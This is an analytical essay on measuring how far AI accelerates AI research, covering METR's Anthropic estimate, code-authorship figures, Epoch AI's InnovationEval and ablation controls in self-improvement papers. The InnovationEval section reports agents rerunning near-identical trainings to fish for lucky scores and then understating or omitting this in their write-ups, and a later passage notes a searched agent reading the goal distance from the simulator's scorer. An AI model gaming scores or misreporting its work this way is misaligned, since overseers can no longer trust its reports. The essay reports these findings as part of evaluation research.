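METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that progress at Anthropic has accelerated. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, until late October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since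 October 2025 this index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends heavily on how METR analyzed the data. Alternative choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

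An acceleration could also have causes other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that the most obvious one, faster growth in training compute, did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

This 80% is a share of the extra speed, not of all progress. If progress is now *s* times as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of the increase, the AI help added since the earlier period accounts for 0.8(*s* − 1)/*s* of current progress. Applying the 80% to each of METR's estimates of *s* gives:

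| Speed relative to the earlier trend | Share of current progress due to added AI help |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7% |
| 1.4 | 23% |
| 1.9 | 38% |
| 2.9 | 52% |

On METR's main estimate, the help AI has added since October 2025 accounts for well under half of Anthropic's progress. The formula leaves out whatever AI was already contributing before then, so AI's full share would be somewhat higher.

The 80% is a judgement, like Lenat's 60/40, though METR had much more evidence and had not taken part in the work it was judging. Outsiders can check little of that evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing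 it might not have settled the question.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's, but it sounded lower in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called this more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Both versions could be accurate, but a reader of the public one would not have known how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July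 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Counting AI's share of the work

Companies can count code and working hours much more easily than progress. Anthropic published such figures in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, and OpenAI followed in September. They count different things:

| Laboratory | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AI wrote most production code | Authorship of code |
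| Google DeepMind | About 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute | Changes in which a person took part |
| Anthropic | Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Authorship of code |
| Anthropic | The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024 | Quantity of code |
| OpenAI | Agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday in August 2026 | Running time |
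| OpenAI | Over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks needed at least one human intervention | Tasks, by the time a person would need |

The two DeepMind figures add up to well over 100%, so they cannot be shares of the same total. When a person steers a change that AI writes, both figures include it in full. Measuring credit by removing each contributor in turn also counts the same work twice, because many changes would not exist without both.

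Google's figures give another reason not to treat the share of code AI writes as its share of the credit. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the company-wide share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the fall of 2025. If those figures were shares of progress, people's share would have fallen from 75% to 25%. With DeepMind's index rising at a steady rate, its researchers would now be achieving a third of what they achieved two years ago. Much more likely, they spend less time typing and more time on other work.

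Faster coding also speeds up only part of the work. If coding takes a fraction *f* of a project's time and AI makes it *k* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times faster. Suppose that coding takes 40% of the time. Making it eight times faster speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.54, and even instant coding could not raise this above 1.67. The rest of the time goes to deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting them. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and notes that computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles shrink.

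Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes may have been valuable, but they did not save Anthropic four years, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to them.

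The 88% is no better as a measure of the human share. Steering can mean correcting a variable name or choosing the method for an entire training run, and each counts as one change. The remaining 12% does not measure what AI could do without people, since people may have built the codebase, set the goal and written the tests for those changes too.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures effort, not results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it adds up the running time of all agents, including those started by other agents, so it equals 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea adds a full workday to the total. In an earlier announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, OpenAI said that its internal use of agents had grown about 22-fold in six months, and that such figures "do not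 measure research progress on their own". The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing supply had also grown a great deal, and more computing allows more experiments whether people or AI write the code.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, using a list of more than sixty tasks drawn up by the research group Epoch AI. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output tokens. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, but it is weak evidence for it, because planning would be a small fraction of the tokens even if agents did all of it. A decision about what to study next year may take a paragraph, while the code for one experiment takes thousands of lines.

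A description of a single achievement can be as misleading as a percentage. OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had independently carried out post-training, the training that follows pretraining, on a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder, the researcher's prompt told Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable processors, launch the training script and check that it was running correctly. Sol did work that a researcher would otherwise have done, but if the configurations and the script already existed, as the wording suggests, people had made most of the decisions that determined what Luna would learn.

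Anthropic tried to measure judgement more directly. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude took an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement, so the 64% does not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise from 51% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments.

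Companies can also ask their staff. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research employees, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found serious problems with an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report. That survey had a small sample, poor framing and poor answer options, and METR's research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

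METR has since piloted an experiment that measures the speed-up from AI instead of relying on people's impressions. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Like CapaBench's, this is an ablation by replacement, but here people work with the model. It shows how much a newer model helped on one task with a clear score, but not how much it helps compared with having no AI, or how much faster a whole laboratory would move.

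Some outside researchers distrust the laboratories' statements altogether. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted in Scientific American, wrote that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". The companies have an interest in appearing to lead, though Anthropic and OpenAI both warned readers not to treat their most impressive numbers as measures of progress.

### Withholding a human result

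Another approach is to test how much of a human research result AI can reach alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Its designers chose a recent human discovery that the models had not seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In this training method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The designers then asked AI agents to invent a training method and compared its gains with those of SDPO.

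GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and had no access to the internet. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. People chose the problem and the measures of success, and supplied a starting codebase and a strong existing method to beat.

By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

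Both models had claimed more. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results, much as a search over noisy scaffolds does. Their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all. A laboratory that relied on the agents' own accounts would therefore have given them too much credit. The time people spend checking such results is also a human contribution, and counts of AI-written code do not include it.

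Newer models came out before the researchers had finished, and these had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without citing it. Most of the credit for that score belongs to the people who invented SDPO, whose work reached Astra through its training data. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. The researchers also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, which suggests that implementing the idea was difficult, as well as coming up with it.

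The test is more convincing than a share of code because it measures a research result, and because withholding the paper distinguishes discovery from recall. But the 15% figure describes what one model achieved alone on one problem, not AI's share of progress at a laboratory. Laboratories use models together with people, and the combination may achieve much more than either would alone. SDPO is also a demanding standard, because people chose it for the test after it had succeeded, and many human projects with 3,000 hours of processor time presumably produce nothing as good. Giving the same task and budget to researchers who had not seen SDPO would show how much of the shortfall is specific to AI.

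Anthropic reported almost the opposite result in April 2026, using a different measure. It asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and scored them on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, while two people working full time for a week would put in about 80 hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models. Still, the agents designed every experiment themselves, so they deserve much of the credit for the result within that setup.

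The contrast with InnovationEval may be due as much to the different baselines as to the different tasks. Anthropic compared its agents with what two people achieved in a week, while Epoch AI compared its agents with a successful published method.

Many research questions have no score that an agent could work toward. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily verified results. The post discusses two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents worked on two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished, and the researchers who had originally studied the questions judged the agents' results.

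The agents did all the engineering in both projects, but the original researchers rejected the results. Counting code would still give AI 100% of the credit, so AI's share of the work can be very different from the share of credit it should get. Two cases are very few, though, and researchers who have already answered a question may be hard to satisfy with a different answer.

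## Which methods published papers use

Researchers can usually rerun a single self-improvement loop with something removed, which is harder to do with a whole laboratory. Fifteen papers from 2025 and 2026 show how often researchers try this and what they remove. The papers are a selected sample, and several were chosen for their unusual controls, so the totals probably make the field look more careful than it is.

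Nine of the fifteen systems appeared in earlier sections. Among the other six, *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that designs model architectures, training data and training algorithms. In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026), coding agents rewrite the programs that steer robots. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine that compares several past attempts before it edits an agent. *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains a language model for a chosen task. *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) presents a loop that edits the checklists and tools of a legal agent. The sixth is VERSE, a coding system that Luo and colleagues discuss in their review of self-improvement in robots.

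A dash in the table means the main experiments include no such test, though an appendix might. "Partly" means only some of the experiments qualify, or the control comes close to qualifying.

| System | Removes part of the loop | Removes a human input | Equal-budget sampling | Counts designer bits | Shapley values | Repeats whole runs | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
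| AIDE² | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| ASI-Evolve | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Partly | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | – | – | – | – | Partly | Yes |
| Embodied agents | – | – | – | – | – | Partly | Yes |
| FlashEvolve | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperagents | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| ImproveAnyTask | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Lean proof search | Yes | – | Partly | – | – | Yes | – |
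| Mendel Gödel Machine | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Parthenon | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Radio network controllers | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Yes | – | – | – | – | Partly | Yes |
| TurboEvolve | Yes | – | Partly | – | – | Yes | – |
| VERSE | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

Of the fifteen papers, twelve remove part of the loop and five remove a human input. AIDE² is in both groups because it replaces a human-engineered agent that was also part of the loop. Twelve papers use a held-out test. Seven repeat whole runs, and four more do so for some experiments. Two include equal-budget sampling, and two others come close. None counts the designers' bits or calculates Shapley values.

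Two of the three papers without a held-out test have a good reason to omit it. One uses the Lean checker to verify proofs, and a proof that passes needs no second test. Most of TurboEvolve's tasks are mathematical bounds, which don't need one either.

The third, Parthenon, does need one. Geng and Liu ran their loop on the ten hardest tasks of a legal benchmark and kept a change only if it raised the score on those tasks. The best score for one base model rose from 45.3% to 55.8%, but the best score cannot fall under this rule, and the scores of individual versions varied by several points from one step to the next. A second base model finished within 0.4 points of the first. The researchers took this as evidence that the loop had built something transferable, but two searches that each keep their luckiest results could also reach similar scores. Across the whole benchmark of 1,251 legal matters,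 the finished system gained 6 to 14 points, but its library holds 1,251 skills, which suggests one for each matter. The researchers kept answers and grading criteria out of the skills, but the matters were still not new to the system.

### Credits that add up to too much

The most common method in the table, removing or replacing one component at a time, is also the one that most easily counts the same points twice. ImproveAnyTask has three modules: one diagnoses the model's errors, one chooses a training strategy, and one tests the data and code on a small scale before full training. Yao and colleagues removed or replaced each in turn, with two complete runs on each of six tasks. The full system raised the average score from 47.4% to 59.0%, a gain of 11.6 points. Removing or replacing a module lowered the score by 7.1, 5.1 or 9.2 points, depending on the module. These drops add up to 21.4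 points, nearly twice the full system's gain.

They also report that Claude Code, a general coding agent, averaged 50.0% on the same six tasks with the same language model and budget but none of the modules, so the three modules together added about 9 points. Removing any one of them erased more than half of that gain, and removing the small-scale trials erased all of it. The modules seem to help mainly in combination, though with only two runs per setting, this could be due to chance.

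The Mendel Gödel Machine paper comes within a line of arithmetic of a Shapley calculation. Its predecessor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, shows the editing agent one failed attempt. The new system adds two other ways of making an edit: comparing one agent's attempts at several tasks, and comparing two agents' attempts at the same task. Liu and colleagues removed each separately, and they also ran the predecessor, which has neither. All four searches used 200 evaluations on about 60 Polyglot programming tasks:

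| | Without comparing agents | Comparing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Without comparing tasks | 77.9% | 79.7% |
| Comparing tasks | 74.6% | 93.2% |

Comparing tasks and comparing agents together add 15.3 points. If each is credited with the points lost when it is removed from the full system, comparing tasks gets 13.5 and comparing agents gets 18.6, for a total of 32.1. Their Shapley values are 5.1 and 10.2, which sum to the actual gain of 15.3.

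But the calculation also makes the result look odd, since neither addition alone was worth more than one extra task. The two additions may depend on each other, or the search that produced the 93.2% agent may have been lucky. That agent scored about the same on all 225 tasks of the benchmark, so its score is sound. Only repeated searches could show whether the method usually finds an agent this good, and Liu and colleagues say cost limited how many they could run. The predecessor also chooses its test tasks differently, so the four scores are not perfectly comparable.

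### ASI-Evolve without its library

ASI-Evolve is one of the few papers that test the loop without human knowledge. In each round of the full system, a language model reads some earlier attempts and entries from a store of human research literature, then writes a new program. An analyzer then condenses the experiment's logs into a lesson for later rounds.

Xu and colleagues ran three versions of the system three times each on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square: the full system, one without the literature, and one without the analyzer. Without the literature, the search stayed at low scores for a long time, then jumped and kept improving, so on this problem the literature mainly saved time. Without the analyzer, the search started well and then levelled off, although some runs still reached the best known result.

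Even without the store, the base model could draw on its pretraining. Circle packing is also an easy test, since independent sampling comes close to the record. The researchers' main results are in other areas, such as designing a more efficient form of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. For that search, they filled the store with about 150 entries from 100 papers and did not report a run without the store.

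Xu and colleagues classified 1,773 designs by where their ideas came from. They traced 51.7% to the literature and 38.2% to the loop's own experience, and classed 10.1% as novel. Among the 105 designs that beat DeltaNet, a human-designed baseline, the shares were 48.6%, 44.8% and 6.6%. These shares imply success rates of 5.6% for ideas from the literature, 6.9% for ideas from experience and 3.9% for novel ones. Xu and colleagues took the larger share from experience among the successful designs as a sign that the loop was learning from its own trials, but a difference between 5.6% and 6.9% could easily arise by chance in a sample this size. The count also has the same weakness as Eurisko's creator records, because a design that extends an earlier one may reuse the human idea behind the earlier design.

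The held-out test leaves less credit to divide. The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the ten benchmarks used in the search, but by only 0.25 on six held-out benchmarks. The 0.97-point gain the researchers emphasize is an average over all sixteen.

### Adding one edit at a time

Zhou and colleagues divided the credit among the edits a loop had found, not among the parts of the loop. They started from published robot agents and ran three search procedures, called ADAS, AFlow and KDLoop, which propose changes, test them in simulation and keep the best version. They then took the original agent, added one discovered edit at a time, and tested each result three times on episodes the search had never used. The figures are changes in success rate, in percentage points:

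| Agent and search | Each edit added alone | Sum | All edits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapGPT, KDLoop | Action descriptions +5.7; stopping rule +0.3 | +6.0 | +5.6 |
| MapGPT, AFlow | Elevation tolerance +5.2; decision rules −0.2; history tags −3.6 | +1.4 | +6.6 |
| ExploreEQA, KDLoop | Answer prior +2.0; new prompt +1.7; answer filter +0.7; letter scoring −0.6 | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| SmartWay, ADAS | Arrival check +1.0; three-sample vote −7.0 | −6.0 | −9.0 |

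In the navigation agent MapGPT, one edit accounts for nearly all of KDLoop's gain. It rewrites the descriptions of possible movements and stops the agent from reacting to small, meaningless differences in elevation. In SmartWay, another navigation agent, a vote among three samples causes most of the damage. The search had kept the vote because the version containing it scored 4 points above the original agent on the search episodes.

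The three edits in AFlow's version of MapGPT may interact, since their separate effects add up to 1.4 points but together they gain 6.6. The history tags look harmful alone, yet the full version did better than the elevation edit without them. Running the full version without the tags would show whether they help when combined with the other edits or the difference is noise.

The table also cannot show whether the searches were needed, because there was no sampling baseline. AFlow and KDLoop independently found ways to tolerate elevation noise, but Claude Opus 4.7 ran both searches. When Zhou and colleagues repeated three of the searches twice more, over 75% of the recorded edits overlapped. The base model may suggest these recurring edits whenever it is asked for improvements. If so, the particular search procedure deserves little of the credit.

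Part of a gain can also come from the test. AFlow's best version of SmartWay got the true distance to the goal, which a real robot would not know, from the simulator's scoring program. Its score rose by 9 points, and the researchers excluded it from their claims.

### The comparison each claim requires

Whether an experiment is good enough depends on what its authors want to say. Luo and colleagues list five claims about self-improvement and the comparison that each one needs:

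| Claim | Comparison required |
|---|---|
| The system performs better | The system before and after, on the same test |
| Something it kept helps later learning | Matched learners with and without the kept data, model or skill |
| Its learning procedure has improved | Old and new procedures, each training matched learners on the same budget |
| Experience has made the improver better | The improver with and without what it learned from earlier repairs, on new failures |
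| The better improver improves itself | Its revised version against both the unrevised improver and a revision made without the acquired knowledge |

The test in the last row is strict. If an improver revises itself and the new version does better, it might have been able to make the same revision before it had learned anything. Repeating the revision without the acquired knowledge checks for this.

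The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents papers report control runs in which the initial editor makes every change. Luo and colleagues point out that this control can show whether revising the editor helped, but not which acquired knowledge was responsible. They found no controlled comparison for either claim among the robot systems they reviewed.

VERSE uses an optimizer that can rewrite its own prompts and tools. With execution tests on every change, it solved 41.05% of held-out coding tasks, compared with 39.20% for a fixed optimizer and 39.81% for the tests alone. Without the tests, self-revision produced nothing that beat the starting version in validation. The gain therefore seems to have depended on both self-revision and the human-designed tests, though each figure comes from a single run.

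Removing a loop's memory can also remove a human contribution. AURA, which plans training for simulated robots, keeps a database of earlier plans, results and human feedback. Without the database, the share of its plans that could start training fell from 99% to 38%. The test removed what the loop had learned along with what people had told it, so the drop doesn't measure either contribution separately.

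### Why the controls are missing

Money and computing time explain much of the pattern. TurboEvolve's model calls cost at most about $10 per run on average, and Yang and colleagues ran every configuration five times. Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations, which cost thousands of dollars each, ran once. One ImproveAnyTask run can occupy eight processors for 24 hours. Testing the four missing combinations of its modules twice on each of six tasks would take 48 runs and up to about 9,200 processor-hours.

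But sampling baselines are rare even though they require no new system and, for program search, take about as much compute as the loop itself. A likelier reason than compute is that finding that independent sampling matches the loop weakens much of the paper's case, whereas finding that the score drops without a module makes that module look important. Removing human knowledge carries a similar risk for researchers who want to show that their system works on its own.

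Yang and colleagues left AlphaEvolve out of their rankings because it has no public version that they could rerun on an equal budget. Other papers copy published scores into one table, so the systems compared can differ in model as well as method. For example, Xu and colleagues compared 17 rounds of their own system using GPT-5-mini with 460 rounds of OpenEvolve using Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7. They also reran OpenEvolve and another system, GEPA, using the same base model as their own, which is a much better comparison.

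Many papers also present a method and a discovery together, and the two need different evidence. One successful run is enough to establish a new packing or a better architecture, but a claim about what produced it needs many runs. Authors with limited money tend to run their controls on a cheap problem. ASI-Evolve runs its ablations on circle packing, but its main results come from model training, where the literature may have mattered more or less than it did for packing.

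### Which gaps better reporting would close

Gideoni and colleagues, whose simple baselines often matched ShinkaEvolve, recommend that researchers give every method in a comparison the same prompt and search space. This would make more of the existing comparisons usable for dividing credit. Xu and colleagues aligned the prompts when they compared ASI-Evolve with OpenEvolve and GEPA, but only ASI-Evolve had the store of literature. If all three had received the same entries, the remaining difference in results would have been due to the loops. Following the recommendation would not fill the sampling column, but a sampling baseline is only fair if it gets the same prompt and search space as the loop.

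They also want authors to disclose the domain knowledge in their prompts, starting programs and search spaces. Disclosure would not change the human-input column, because a list of hints is not an ablation, but it would let other researchers run the missing ablation. It would also allow a rough count of the designers' bits, subject to the usual problems with such counts.

Their third recommendation, repeated evaluation, protects against lucky scores. One version of SmartWay scored 32%, 35% and 26% on the same episodes, so a single test could have made it look much better or worse than it was. But repeating an agent's test is different from repeating the search that produced the agent. Zhou and colleagues tested each selected agent three times, but ran only three of their twelve searches three times. Researchers would need to repeat the searches too to fill the gaps in the repeated-runs column.

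Luo and colleagues therefore ask authors to report the number of independent training runs and trials, and how they chose the tasks and checkpoints. They also want authors to account for all resources used, including failed runs and human time. This would extend the token ledgers used for programming contests to cover the designers' own work.

None of these recommendations includes computing Shapley values, but following them all would make the calculation feasible, because someone can remove the designers' knowledge once it is listed.
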